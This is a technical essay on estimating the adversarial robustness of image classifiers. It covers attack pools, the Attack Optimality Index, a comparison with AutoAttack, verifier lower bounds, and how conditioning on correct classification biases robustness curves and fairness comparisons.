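A successful attack returns a particular perturbation, and anyone can confirm that it works by running the classifier on the perturbed image. The smallest fooling perturbation can't be larger than this one. If D is the true distance for an image and d is the attack's distance, then D ≤ d. Every image with d ≤ ε therefore also has D ≤ ε, so the share of images that the attack fools within ε is never more than the share that can be fooled. On the sample, the estimated R(ε) is either correct or too low. (It can still be higher than the population's R(ε), because the sample may happen to contain unusually fragile images.)

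Suppose an attack on the five images from the first section, whose true distances are 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, returns distances of 0, 3, 7, 9 and 20. At ε = 6, the estimate is 2/5 and the true share is 3/5. At ε = 8, both are 3/5, because the error on the third image affects the estimate only when ε is between 5 and 7.

The errors can be very large. Pintor and colleagues ran three attacks, FAB, BB and FMN, on 1,000 MNIST test images, using a network trained to be verifiably robust. The median ℓ1 distance was 109.4 with FAB, 5.44 with BB and 1.96 with FMN. Using FAB alone would therefore have overstated the median distance by a factor of more than 50. These figures already take the best of at least ten runs per image with different settings or starting points. With one setting for all images, FMN's median was 4.99.

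Since every successful attack gives a valid upper bound, the smallest of several bounds is valid too. Scionis and colleagues therefore run a pool of attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them finds:

d_pool(x) = min over attacks A in the pool of d_A(x).

If one attack returns distances of 4 and 9 for two images and another returns 6 and 7, the pool keeps the smaller distance for each image, 4 and 7, and its curve is more accurate than either attack's own. Adding an attack to the pool can never increase a distance or decrease the estimated R.

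### Scoring an attack against a pool

Cinà and colleagues devised a score for how close a single attack comes to the pool. They called it local optimality, and Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index. It uses the area under the robust accuracy curve, or AUREC. For an attack A,

AUREC_A = ∫ (1 − R_A(ε)) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_min,

where R_A is the robustness curve estimated with attack A, and ε_min is the smallest perturbation size at which the pool has fooled the classifier on every image. A stronger attack finds smaller distances and so has a smaller area. If an attack found nothing at all within ε_min, robust accuracy would stay at the clean accuracy a, and the area would be a·ε_min. The index is the attack's reduction of this area as a share of the pool's reduction:

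AOI(A) = (a·ε_min − AUREC_A) / (a·ε_min − AUREC_pool).

Suppose the pool's distances for five images are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and attack A returns 0, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε_min is 8, so a·ε_min is 6.4. The pool's area is its mean distance, 4.0. The attack's area is 4.2, because the integral stops at 8, so the distance of 12 counts as 8. The index is (6.4 − 4.2)/(6.4 − 4.0), or about 0.92.

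An attack can have an index of 99% even when its distances differ from the pool's by more than 1%. If the fifth image had a distance of 80 for both the pool and the attack, the same error on the second image would give an index of 0.996. A single very robust image increases ε_min, so errors on the other images lower the index less. Cinà and colleagues intended the index to be more lenient when a classifier is harder to attack, but this makes high scores difficult to interpret without the distances.

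The tests covered five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack's average index was 98.4% under ℓ0, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Scores also varied between implementations of the same attack. Under ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored only about 26%. By default, the ART version restarted the attack five times at each ε, which used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbations.

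### Comparing pools with AutoAttack

Running every attack in a large pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small ensembles that perform nearly as well as the whole pool. They used the same 30 defences as in their rankings, with 1,000 images each. The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and APGD_min. Where an attack allowed it, they added runs from random starting points and targeted runs, which steer the search towards a chosen wrong label.

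They used 17 of the defences to build the ensembles. Starting with no attacks, a greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would improve the average index most per added query. They saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries for FMN and the other 3,200 for variants of APGD_min.

Scionis and colleagues used the other 13 defences for a comparison with AutoAttack. They joined AutoAttack's results at ten perturbation sizes with straight lines to get a curve. The table compares AutoAttack with the ensemble that uses 12,000 queries.

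| Result on 13 held-out defences | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean index, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Mean index, ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Defences where the ensemble's index is at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Ensemble's mean robust accuracy at the standard ε, compared with AutoAttack's | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Defences where the ensemble's robust accuracy is at least as low | 10 | 13 | 5 |

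A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Over whole curves, the ensemble is stronger under all three norms. Its lead under ℓ∞ is only about 0.3 points, which is weak evidence because linear interpolation between the ten measurements also introduces error. The ℓ2 result is more reliable because it also appears at the standard ε, where no interpolation is needed. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack missed adversarial perturbations within the budget on at least 48 of the 1,000 images.

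AutoAttack stays slightly ahead at the standard ε under ℓ∞, the setting used by the best-known leaderboards. The mean difference is 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, and the largest gap, for another ImageNet model, is nine images. Scionis and colleagues point out that the greedy algorithm optimised the whole curve, while AutoAttack concentrates on that ε. Someone who needs only the ℓ∞ figure at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. The best estimate would come from running both and counting an image as fooled if either succeeds.

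The query counts of AutoAttack and the ensemble are hard to compare directly. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so under ℓ∞ its average ranged from 192 queries per image for the weakest held-out model to 6,691 for the strongest. Those queries estimate a single point on the curve, while the ensemble estimates the whole curve with a number of queries fixed in advance. Increasing that number from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the mean index by only 1.1 points under ℓ1 and 0.3 under ℓ∞.

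All these scores are relative to the pool, so an index of 100% would mean only that an attack matches the pool's best distances, which may be far from minimal. A new attack that finds smaller distances would lower the scores of the old ones. Every attack in the pool also follows gradients, so if a classifier contains a step without a useful gradient, they can all fail and still score well relative to one another. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not evaluate such defences faithfully. AutoAttack is partly protected from this problem because one of its four attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

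Upper bounds also can't prove that one classifier is more robust than another. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its robust accuracy curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, so a full evaluation with the same ensemble would give the same result. But a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve below the new one's. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on the distances.

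### Proving a distance from below

A verifier gives lower bounds on the size of the minimal perturbation. Given an image and an ε, it either proves that no perturbation of size at most ε causes a misclassification or finds one that does. Bosman and colleagues used a branch-and-bound verifier for their first experiments. It turns the question into an optimisation problem and splits the set of possible solutions into smaller and smaller parts until it has ruled out every part or found an adversarial example.

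The critical ε of a correctly classified image is the largest perturbation size up to which the image is provably safe. In theory, it is indistinguishably close to the minimal adversarial perturbation. To find it, Bosman and colleagues ran a verifier using values of ε from a grid of 200, spaced 0.002 apart from 0.001 to 0.399, and measured perturbations under ℓ∞. In their example, the verifier proves that an image is safe at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, so they record 0.003. The minimal perturbation is larger than 0.003 and no larger than 0.005, and only a finer grid could narrow that range.

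Recording the lower end makes the distances slightly too small, so a curve built from them is too high. A curve built from attacks is too low, so the true curve for the sample lies between the two. If an attack on the same image found a perturbation of size 0.0046, the distance would lie between 0.003 and 0.0046.

Testing all 200 values of ε would take far too long, but the result at one value determines the results at many others. If an image is safe at one ε, it is safe at every smaller ε, and a perturbation that fools the classifier at one ε is also available at every larger ε. Ordinary binary search therefore tests the middle of the remaining range, but one slow query delays the whole search. Bosman and colleagues instead use k-binary search, which runs k queries at once and cancels any that another query's result has made unnecessary.

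Here is how the search could reach their result with k = 2, if adversarial examples turn up quickly at the larger values:

| Round | ε values tested | Outcome | Values still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 and 0.267 | broken at 0.133, so the search cancels 0.267 | 0.001 to 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.043 and 0.087 | broken at 0.043, so the search cancels 0.087 | 0.001 to 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.013 and 0.027 | broken at 0.013, so the search cancels 0.027 | 0.001 to 0.011 |
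| 4 | 0.003 and 0.007 | safe at 0.003, broken at 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.005 | broken | none |

Ordinary binary search over 200 values can take eight rounds. The parallel version starts more queries but needs fewer rounds.

Bosman and colleagues measured the computing time on their 12 small MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per query. The figures are averages per image and per network.

| Queries run at once (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
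|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | 12.7 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| Processor time, hours | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Waiting time, hours | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Running two queries at once cuts the waiting time by 31% but uses 25% more processor time. Running eight gives the shortest wait but uses more than twice the processor time of two. At sixteen the wait grows again, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory. Every number of simultaneous queries eventually gave the same critical values.

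Even so, verification is far slower than an attack. At 3.5 processor hours per image, measuring all 10,000 MNIST test images for one small network would take about four years on one processor core. FMN needs less than ten seconds for a run of 1,000 queries on an MNIST network, based on times Pintor and colleagues measured on one graphics card. The networks and hardware differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of more than a thousand. For larger networks, verification often runs out of time or memory, and the gap between the proved lower bound and the smallest known fooling perturbation can be wide.

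## How conditioning on correct classification biases the curve

Some researchers keep the zero distances of misclassified inputs when they draw a robustness curve, and others leave those inputs out. Leaving them out gives the conditional curve,

R_c(ε) = P(D ≤ ε | f(x) = y),

where D is again the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. R_c(ε) is the share of correctly classified inputs that a perturbation of size at most ε can fool. It starts at zero for every classifier, however inaccurate, because with no perturbation all of these inputs are right by definition.

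### How the two curves are related

An input withstands every perturbation up to size ε if the classifier labels it correctly to begin with and D is larger than ε. The probability of both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

1 − R(ε) = P(f(x) = y) · P(D > ε | f(x) = y) = a(1 − R_c(ε)).

Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy times conditional robust accuracy, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under perturbation. In the earlier ten-input example, the classifier gets eight inputs right, and three of those eight fail at ε = 1. So R_c(1) is 3/8, or 0.375, and conditional robust accuracy is 0.625. Multiplying by the clean accuracy of 0.8 gives a robust accuracy of 0.5, which agrees with 1 − R(1) = 0.5.

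The same identity gives the gap between the curves:

R(ε) − R_c(ε) = (1 − a)(1 − R_c(ε)).

In the example, the gap is 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125 at ε = 1. The conditional curve is never above R. The gap is 1 − a at ε = 0 and shrinks to zero as the perturbations become large enough to fool the classifier on every input.

The mean distance over all inputs is likewise the accuracy times the mean over correctly classified inputs, because misclassified inputs have distance zero and add nothing to the sum. The eight correctly classified inputs have a mean distance of 1.8625, so the mean over all ten is 0.8 × 1.8625 = 1.49.

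Conditioning on correct classification makes a modest difference for a very accurate classifier. For the network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, R(8/255) is 0.263 and R_c(8/255) is 0.213. Many robust networks are much less accurate.

### Both practices in published work

Risse et al., Scionis et al. and Yang et al. count misclassified inputs as failures at every ε. Yang et al. call a classifier robust at an input if its prediction stays the same for every perturbation of size at most ε, and astute if the prediction also stays correct. They measure astuteness over all inputs, so it equals robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε). *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues that astuteness is the more appropriate measure when both robustness and accuracy matter.

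Bosman and colleagues leave out misclassified images, so they could use between 76 and 100 of their 100 MNIST test images, depending on the network. They acknowledge that the set of images may vary between networks. They use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of correctly classified images that are robust, so one of their networks has a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.012 on the training images although it mislabels one of the 100. Their introduction cites Yang and colleagues for a definition that ignores misclassified inputs, but the definition of astuteness in that paper counts them as failures.

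Papers about attacks often use both conventions. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues compute a classifier's accuracy under attack over all N test inputs, but they compute the success rate of an untargeted attack over the M inputs that the classifier labels correctly when unperturbed. The success rate at ε thus estimates R_c(ε), and the accuracy estimates 1 − R(ε). One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in their benchmark has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which an iterative gradient attack reduces to 48.3% at 8/255. The network misclassifies 51.7% of images under attack, but the attack's success rate is 1 − 48.3/87.3, or about 45%.

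Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input, and that some accept any change of label, which leads to the prediction-change curve. The easiest way to tell which convention a plot follows is to check its value at ε = 0. If the classifier makes some errors, a rising curve that starts at the error rate is R, and one that starts at zero is either R_c or the prediction-change curve.

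### An unbiased estimate of a different quantity

The conditional sample gives an unbiased estimate of R_c. Drawing inputs independently and keeping those the classifier gets right yields independent draws from the population of correctly classified inputs. The expected share of these with D ≤ ε is exactly R_c(ε).

Treating this share as the classifier's robustness on all inputs introduces severe selection bias, because an input is kept only if D > 0, and D is the quantity being measured. A larger sample doesn't remove the bias. In the ten-input example, the conditional estimate at ε = 1 would converge to 0.375, while the share of all inputs that fail is 0.5.

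Comparing two classifiers adds a further problem, because each is tested only on the inputs it classifies correctly. A classifier that mislabels the inputs that are hardest for it removes them from its own robustness test, which can make it look more robust than a classifier that labels them correctly. The same problem arises if hospitals report how long patients live after a risky operation but count only those who survive the operation itself. A hospital that loses its frailest patients during surgery reports the average for a hardier group, and if a better surgeon saved some of those patients, that average might well fall.

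### How a comparison can reverse

Suppose 60 of 100 inputs are easy and 40 are hard. Classifier A gets the easy inputs right, each with a distance of 3, and gets the hard ones wrong. Classifier B gets all 100 right, with a distance of 3 for each easy input and 1 for each hard input.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on the 60 easy inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Distance on the 40 hard inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 100% |
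| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Conditional robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 100% | 60% |
| Mean distance, all inputs | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Mean distance, correctly classified inputs | 3 | 2.2 |

B is at least as good as A on every input, so its curve R is never above A's. For ε below 1, R is 0 for B and 0.4 for A. The conditional curves make A look better. From ε = 1 until just below ε = 3, R_c is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, and at all other values of ε the two are equal. Anyone who saw only the conditional curves would choose A, even though it misclassifies 40% of unperturbed inputs.

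At ε = 2 the two classifiers have the same robust accuracy over all inputs, but the conditional curve can also be higher for a strictly worse classifier. If B's distance were 2.5 on ten of the hard inputs, its robust accuracy at ε = 2 would be 70%, compared with 60% for A. Its conditional robust accuracy would also be 70%, still below A's 100%.

To find out when this happens, write S for robust accuracy at some fixed ε. Conditional robust accuracy is then S/a. Suppose A is the less accurate classifier, so a_A < a_B. A leads on the conditional curve if S_A/a_A > S_B/a_B, which is the same as S_A/S_B > a_A/a_B. B leads on all inputs if S_A/S_B < 1. The ranking therefore reverses when

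a_A/a_B < S_A/S_B < 1.

With the modified B, the ratio of accuracies, a_A/a_B, is 0.6 and the ratio of robust accuracies, S_A/S_B, is 60/70, or about 0.86, which lies inside this range. A leads on both measures if S_A/S_B is above 1, and B leads on both if it is below a_A/a_B.

The range is empty when the two classifiers have the same clean accuracy, and it widens as their clean accuracies move apart. Suppose A's clean accuracy is 85%, B's is 94%, and B's robust accuracy is 60%. Conditioning then wrongly ranks A above B if A's robust accuracy is between 54.3% and 60%. The error always favours the classifier with lower clean accuracy, because conditioning multiplies S_A/S_B by a_B/a_A, which is greater than 1.

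Conditioning is especially likely to reverse the ranking of two classifiers at small perturbation sizes. At these sizes, the more accurate classifier normally has the lower curve when all inputs are counted, so the ranking reverses if the less accurate one has the lower conditional curve.

A classifier that gives every input the same label is an extreme case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses one that always answers "dog" to argue that evidence of robustness can't directly support a claim of reliability unless the evaluation uses the true label. The conditional curve uses the true label, but this classifier still gets a perfect score. The curve includes only the dogs, which the classifier labels correctly under any perturbation, so R_c is zero at every ε. The evaluation therefore also has to include the inputs that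 the classifier gets wrong.

### Reversals in real networks

Bosman and colleagues' results contain reversals of this kind. Besides verifying networks, they measured robust accuracy with a PGD attack for eight network designs, four trained on CIFAR-10 and four on German traffic signs. They trained each design adversarially with PGD and, separately, with FGSM, the one-step attack behind Goodfellow and colleagues' panda example. The table shows three of the eight designs. The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

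| Network and data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Conditional robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 36.7% | 30.8% | 83.9% |
| | PGD | 51.0% | 37.6% | 73.7% |
| Small residual network, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 43.9% | 35.7% | 81.3% |
| | PGD | 52.0% | 41.5% | 79.8% |
| Convolutional, traffic signs | FGSM | 88.5% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| | PGD | 72.4% | 55.1% | 76.1% |

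In each pair, the network with the higher robust accuracy has the lower conditional robust accuracy. For the fully connected network, PGD training gives robust accuracy that is 6.8 points higher on all images but 10.2 points lower on the images each network classifies correctly. The ratio of robust accuracies (0.82) exceeds the ratio of clean accuracies (0.72), as a reversal requires. The effect is not specific to FGSM training, since the PGD-trained traffic-sign network is the less accurate one and conditioning favors it.

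The ranking of the training methods also reverses for a fourth design, a larger residual network, although its conditional gap at 4/255 is only 0.6 points. At 8/255, the ranking again reverses for all four designs. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks score almost the same at this radius when all images are counted, with 25.6% for FGSM and 26.4% for PGD, but their conditional figures are 69.8% and 51.8%. In the other four designs, the same training method leads on both measures.

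The verified distances show a similar effect. For one MNIST network design, Bosman and colleagues report a mean critical ε that is 30% higher after PGD training (0.290) than after FGSM training (0.223). These means include only correctly classified images, and the PGD-trained network got only 77 of the 100 test images right, while the FGSM-trained network got all 100. Counting the 23 errors as zeros lowers the PGD-trained network's mean to 0.77 × 0.290 = 0.223, the same as the FGSM-trained network's.

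The two networks still differ in robustness. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network has a robust accuracy of 63.2% on the test set, while the FGSM-trained one has only 15.4%. PGD training produced more outright errors and also more images with large distances, but the conditional mean omits the errors.

Conditioning can also mislead someone who is tuning a single training method. Yang and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, a method whose parameter β controls how strongly training penalises changes in the output near each image. On a subset of ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 90.75% to 88.92% and left robust accuracy at ε = 0.005 almost unchanged (82.28% and 82.13%). Conditional robust accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.4%, which looks like an improvement but happened only because the network misclassified more clean images.

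### Selection as truncation

The examples so far depend on particular networks, but a simple model shows why the conditional curve tends to understate differences. Each input has a signed margin M, measured in units of perturbation size. If the classifier is right, M is the size D of the smallest perturbation that fools it. If it is wrong, M is minus the size of the smallest perturbation that would correct the label. Clean accuracy is the probability that M is positive.

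R replaces every negative margin with zero. This is censoring, because the input stays in the sample but its exact margin is lost. R_c discards every input with a negative margin, which is truncation. Truncation removes the lower tail of the margin distribution, which is larger for a weaker classifier.

Suppose, as an illustration, that M has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density. Clean accuracy is then Φ(μ), and the mean distance among correctly classified inputs is

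μ + φ(μ)/Φ(μ).

The second term is how much truncation raises the mean. It is small when nearly all inputs have positive margins, and it grows as μ falls.

| Mean margin μ | Clean accuracy | Mean distance, all inputs | Mean distance, correct inputs | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Conditional robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.01 | 2.06 | 93% | 95% |
| 1 | 84% | 1.08 | 1.29 | 69% | 82% |
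| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 31% | 62% |
| −1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 7% | 42% |

Lowering μ from 1 to 0 moves every input a full unit towards error or deeper into it. Accuracy falls from 84% to 50%, but the conditional mean distance falls by only about half a unit, from 1.29 to 0.80, because the two means are taken over different inputs. At μ = 1, 34% of all inputs have margins between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.54, and they lower the conditional mean. After the shift, the classifier gets all of them wrong, so the conditional mean no longer includes them. The inputs that remain each lost a full unit, and their average distance fell from 1.80 to 0.80.

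If the standard deviations are equal, truncation in this model shrinks differences without reversing them, so the classifier with the higher mean margin has the lower curve under both conventions. A reversal requires distributions of different shapes, such as when the less accurate classifier has more spread-out margins. Let B have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, as before, and let A have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, which gives A a clean accuracy of 50%. At ε = 1.5, robust accuracy is 23% for A and 31% for B, but conditional robust accuracy is 45% for A and 37% for B. Truncation has removed half of A's inputs, and many of the rest have very large margins.

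Real margins may not be normally distributed, but the mechanism only requires that some of a classifier's fragile correct decisions become errors when the classifier gets worse.

### When the conditional curve is useful

One good reason to want R_c is to measure how fragile correct decisions are. For example, if a detector currently flags a malicious file, the attacker wants to know how much of the file has to change before the detector misses it. Files that the detector already misses are irrelevant to this question because they need no attack.

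The same reasoning supports Dong and colleagues' definition of attack success. If misclassified inputs counted as successes, an attack that did nothing would have a 40% success rate against classifier A in the 100-input illustration. Their definition counts only the errors the attack causes and divides by the number of correctly classified inputs.

R_c also separates fragility from ordinary error, whereas R combines them. For the top RobustBench network, R(8/255) is about 26%. Errors on unperturbed images make up 6.3 percentage points of this, and perturbations cause the other 20, so R_c(8/255) is about 21%. A classifier with 75% clean accuracy that lost only 2% of its correct decisions at 8/255 would also have an R of about 26%, but its R_c would be 2%. Its developers should work on accuracy, while the developers of the RobustBench network should work on robustness.

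The choice of curve doesn't affect comparisons between attacks on one classifier. Every attack faces the same correctly classified inputs, so conditioning divides all the areas under the robust accuracy curves by the classifier's accuracy a. This factor cancels in the Attack Optimality Index because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It doesn't cancel in Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index, which compares different classifiers. Using conditional curves there would have divided each classifier's area by its own accuracy, which would have increased the areas of the least accurate classifiers by the largest factor.

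Conditioning loses no information about R if the evaluation also reports a, since R(ε) = 1 − a(1 − R_c(ε)). a must be the accuracy on the same inputs to recover the sample's curve exactly. For the PGD-trained MNIST network, that is 77 correct out of 100, not the 78.2% it achieves on the full test set. Bosman and colleagues publish these counts in an appendix, so readers can do the conversion, but the plotted curves don't include them.

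R_c is therefore a sound way to describe one classifier, but a poor basis for choosing between two that differ in accuracy. Converting both curves to R gives a fair comparison of how often each classifier fails. Determining which one is less fragile on the same images requires a different adjustment, such as restricting both curves to the images that both classifiers get right.

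## Comparing classifiers that are correct on different inputs

When two classifiers are tested on the same images, each usually gets some right that the other gets wrong. There are three ways to compare their robustness, and they can give different results because they measure different things.

Comparing R(ε) over all inputs shows which classifier is wrong more often when an attacker can make changes of size up to ε, which is what someone choosing a classifier to use needs to know. Reporting clean accuracy a next to R_c(ε) separates errors that need no attacker from correct decisions that an attacker can overturn. To find which classifier withstands larger perturbations on the same images, one can compare distances on the common correct set, which contains the inputs that every classifier labels correctly. The first two comparisons do not show this.

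At ε = 2, each comparison has a different outcome in the version of the 100-input illustration where B has a distance of 2.5 on ten of the 40 hard inputs and 1 on the other 30.

| Comparison at ε = 2 | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, all 100 inputs | 60% | 70% | B |
| Conditional robust accuracy, each classifier's own correct inputs | 100% | 70% | A |
| Robust accuracy on the 60 inputs that both get right | 100% | 100% | neither |

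The common correct set removes A's false lead in the middle row, but it also removes B's real advantage. To see where the advantage went, write S for robust accuracy at ε and sort the inputs by which classifier is right:

S_B − S_A = [P(both right, D_B > ε) − P(both right, D_A > ε)] + P(only B right, D_B > ε) − P(only A right, D_A > ε).

Comparing the classifiers on the common correct set measures only the bracketed term, which is zero here. B's ten-point lead comes from inputs that only B gets right. Reporting all three parts requires no further measurements once the distances are known.

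### How the common correct set behaves

On the common correct set, both classifiers are evaluated on the same images, so neither can gain from the exclusion of only the images it misclassifies. One can also subtract their distances image by image, which makes paired tests possible. But the set can be small. Its share of all inputs is at most the lowest accuracy among the classifiers, and it can be as low as 1 minus the sum of their error rates, or zero if that is negative. For ten classifiers with 90% accuracy, the share is 90% if they all misclassify the same inputs, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if their errors are independent, and zero if each misclassifies a different tenth.

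Real networks make many of the same mistakes. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks using 1,000 images, 327 of which all 18 networks classified correctly. If the networks' errors were independent, this common set would contain about two images. The weakest network, a small MobileNet, has 41.5% accuracy, which limits the set to roughly 415 images. The strongest, NASNet, has 82.7% accuracy, so a comparison on the common set ignores about 500 of the images it classifies correctly.

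In their main analysis, Su and colleagues left out each network's own misclassified images and found that smaller perturbations were enough to fool the more accurate networks. The average perturbation size was almost linear in the logarithm of the error rate. Conditioning on correct classification could produce such a pattern by itself, because it removes more of the hard images for the less accurate networks. Su and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, and the results agreed with the main ones. Conditioning therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for those images.

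That last restriction is hard to avoid. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that all models in a varied collection classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet validation images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. The models differed clearly only after both groups were removed. The 46.0% are the collection's common correct set, so a comparison on this set would leave out every image on which the models disagree. People could also predict with 81.4% accuracy which images were "trivial" or "impossible" for the models, which suggests that easiness is largely a property of the images. These results concern labels, and two networks that both label an easy image correctly can still have very different adversarial distances on it. But a classifier in use also encounters hard images, and the common set provides little information about those.

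The set of inputs that every classifier labels correctly also depends on which classifiers are compared. Suppose F and G both label ten inputs correctly. F has a distance of 4 on six of them and 1 on the other four, while G has a distance of 3 on all ten. G has the higher mean, 3 to 2.8. If the comparison also includes a third classifier that mislabels the four inputs where F's distance is 1, only six inputs remain. F's mean rises to 4 while G's stays at 3, so F now ranks above G although neither classifier has changed.

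Using a separate common set for each pair prevents this, but then the pairwise results may not form a ranking. Here are distances for three classifiers on three equally large groups of inputs:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Group 3 is the only group that F and G both classify correctly, and F is more robust there. G is more robust than H on group 1, and H is more robust than F on group 2. Yet all three have the same accuracy, R and R_c, so a common correct set is best used to check a particular claim about two classifiers, as a supplement to R.

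### Whether the same images are fragile for different networks

Bosman and colleagues used pairwise common sets to test whether an image that is easy to attack on one network is also easy to attack on another. For each pair of their 12 MNIST networks, they took the images that both networks classify correctly and ranked them by critical ε, once for each network. They computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

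| Images | Average correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Test | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The highest correlations are between networks with similar architectures. The networks mnist-net and relu_4_1024 have the lowest correlation in both rows. Each pair has at most 100 images, so a single correlation near 0.4 is uncertain by almost 0.2 in either direction. The averages over all 66 pairs therefore deserve more weight than any one pair's correlation.

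These correlations don't show which network is more robust. If one network's distances were exactly twice another's, the correlation would still be 1. To compare robustness, Bosman and colleagues went back to measuring each network on the images it classified correctly.

The correlations help explain why the common set favours robust images. If fragility is partly shared between networks, an image that one network mislabels is likely to be relatively fragile for the other, and removing it raises the other network's average distance. But the correlation on test images is only 0.39, so the other network will handle many of the removed images well. Removing the mislabelled images may also have lowered the measured correlations, because it removes images at the fragile end of the range.

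### Classes and demographic groups

A common correct set doesn't help compare one classifier's robustness on different groups of inputs, such as cats and trucks or men's and women's faces, because the groups contain different images. One has to choose between R and R_c for each group.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, use both without saying so. They say that a classifier has "robustness bias" if the inputs in one group lie significantly closer to a decision boundary, or farther from one, than other inputs. For a group g and a perturbation size ε, they measure it by

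RB(g, ε) = |P(D > ε | x in g, correctly classified) − P(D > ε | x not in g, correctly classified)|.

This is the gap between two conditional curves. However, the curves they plot show the number of group members that are correctly classified and have D > ε, divided by the number of all members. That is robust accuracy, 1 − R, for the group. Their summary index compares the areas under these plotted curves. The area is the group's mean distance with errors counted as zero, so it equals the group's accuracy a_g times the mean distance m_g of its correctly classified members. With just two groups, g and h, the index is

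(area_g − area_h) / area_h = (a_g m_g) / (a_h m_h) − 1.

Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of group g and 90% of group h, and the correctly classified members of both groups have the same distribution of distances. RB is then zero at every ε, but the index is 0.6/0.9 − 1, or about −0.33, so g appears a third less robust only because the classifier is less accurate on it. If instead the correctly classified members of g have a mean distance of 3 and those of h a mean of 2, both areas are 1.8 and the index is zero. In that case g appears more robust on the conditional curves, even though its error rate is four times that of h.

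The index contains accuracy as a factor, so Nanda and colleagues can't be right to call it "orthogonal and complementary" to traditional notions of fairness, which depend on a model's outputs. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, they trained networks to predict a person's age group. (They consider the task itself flawed and use it only as a demonstration.) The index tended to be low for people aged 40 to 60 and for people whom the dataset labels black, and high for children up to 15 and people labelled Asian. These patterns held across all the networks and are evidence of unequal performance under attack. But because the index includes accuracy, you need each group's clean accuracy to tell how much of the inequality is fragility and how much is ordinary error.

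The choice of attack has little effect on the direction of the differences. Across 151 groups in several datasets and five networks, the index had the same sign under two attacks in 708 of 755 cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both attacks used the same correctly classified images, and a large difference in accuracy would give both indices the same sign.

Nanda and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by adding a penalty based on the conditional gap to training. In principle, a network can lower such a penalty by misclassifying the fragile members of the disadvantaged group, which removes them from the group's conditional curve. The ordinary training objective discourages these errors, but anyone who uses the penalty should check that the group's accuracy has not fallen.

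Conditioning raises the same problem when comparing classes. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues verified three MNIST networks on 100 test images of each digit and, separately, 100 training images. They removed the misclassified images from each class's distribution, but add that these images have a critical ε of essentially zero and should count towards robust accuracy and "robust recall", the share of a class that stays correctly classified under every perturbation up to a given size.

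The number of images removed varies widely. For the network relu_4_1024, all 100 test images of ones remained, but only 83 of the 100 eights did. If, hypothetically, 90% of the remaining eights and 80% of the ones withstood a perturbation of some size, the eights would look more robust. But only about 75% of all 100 eights (0.83 × 90%) would be both correctly classified and robust, compared with 80% of the ones.

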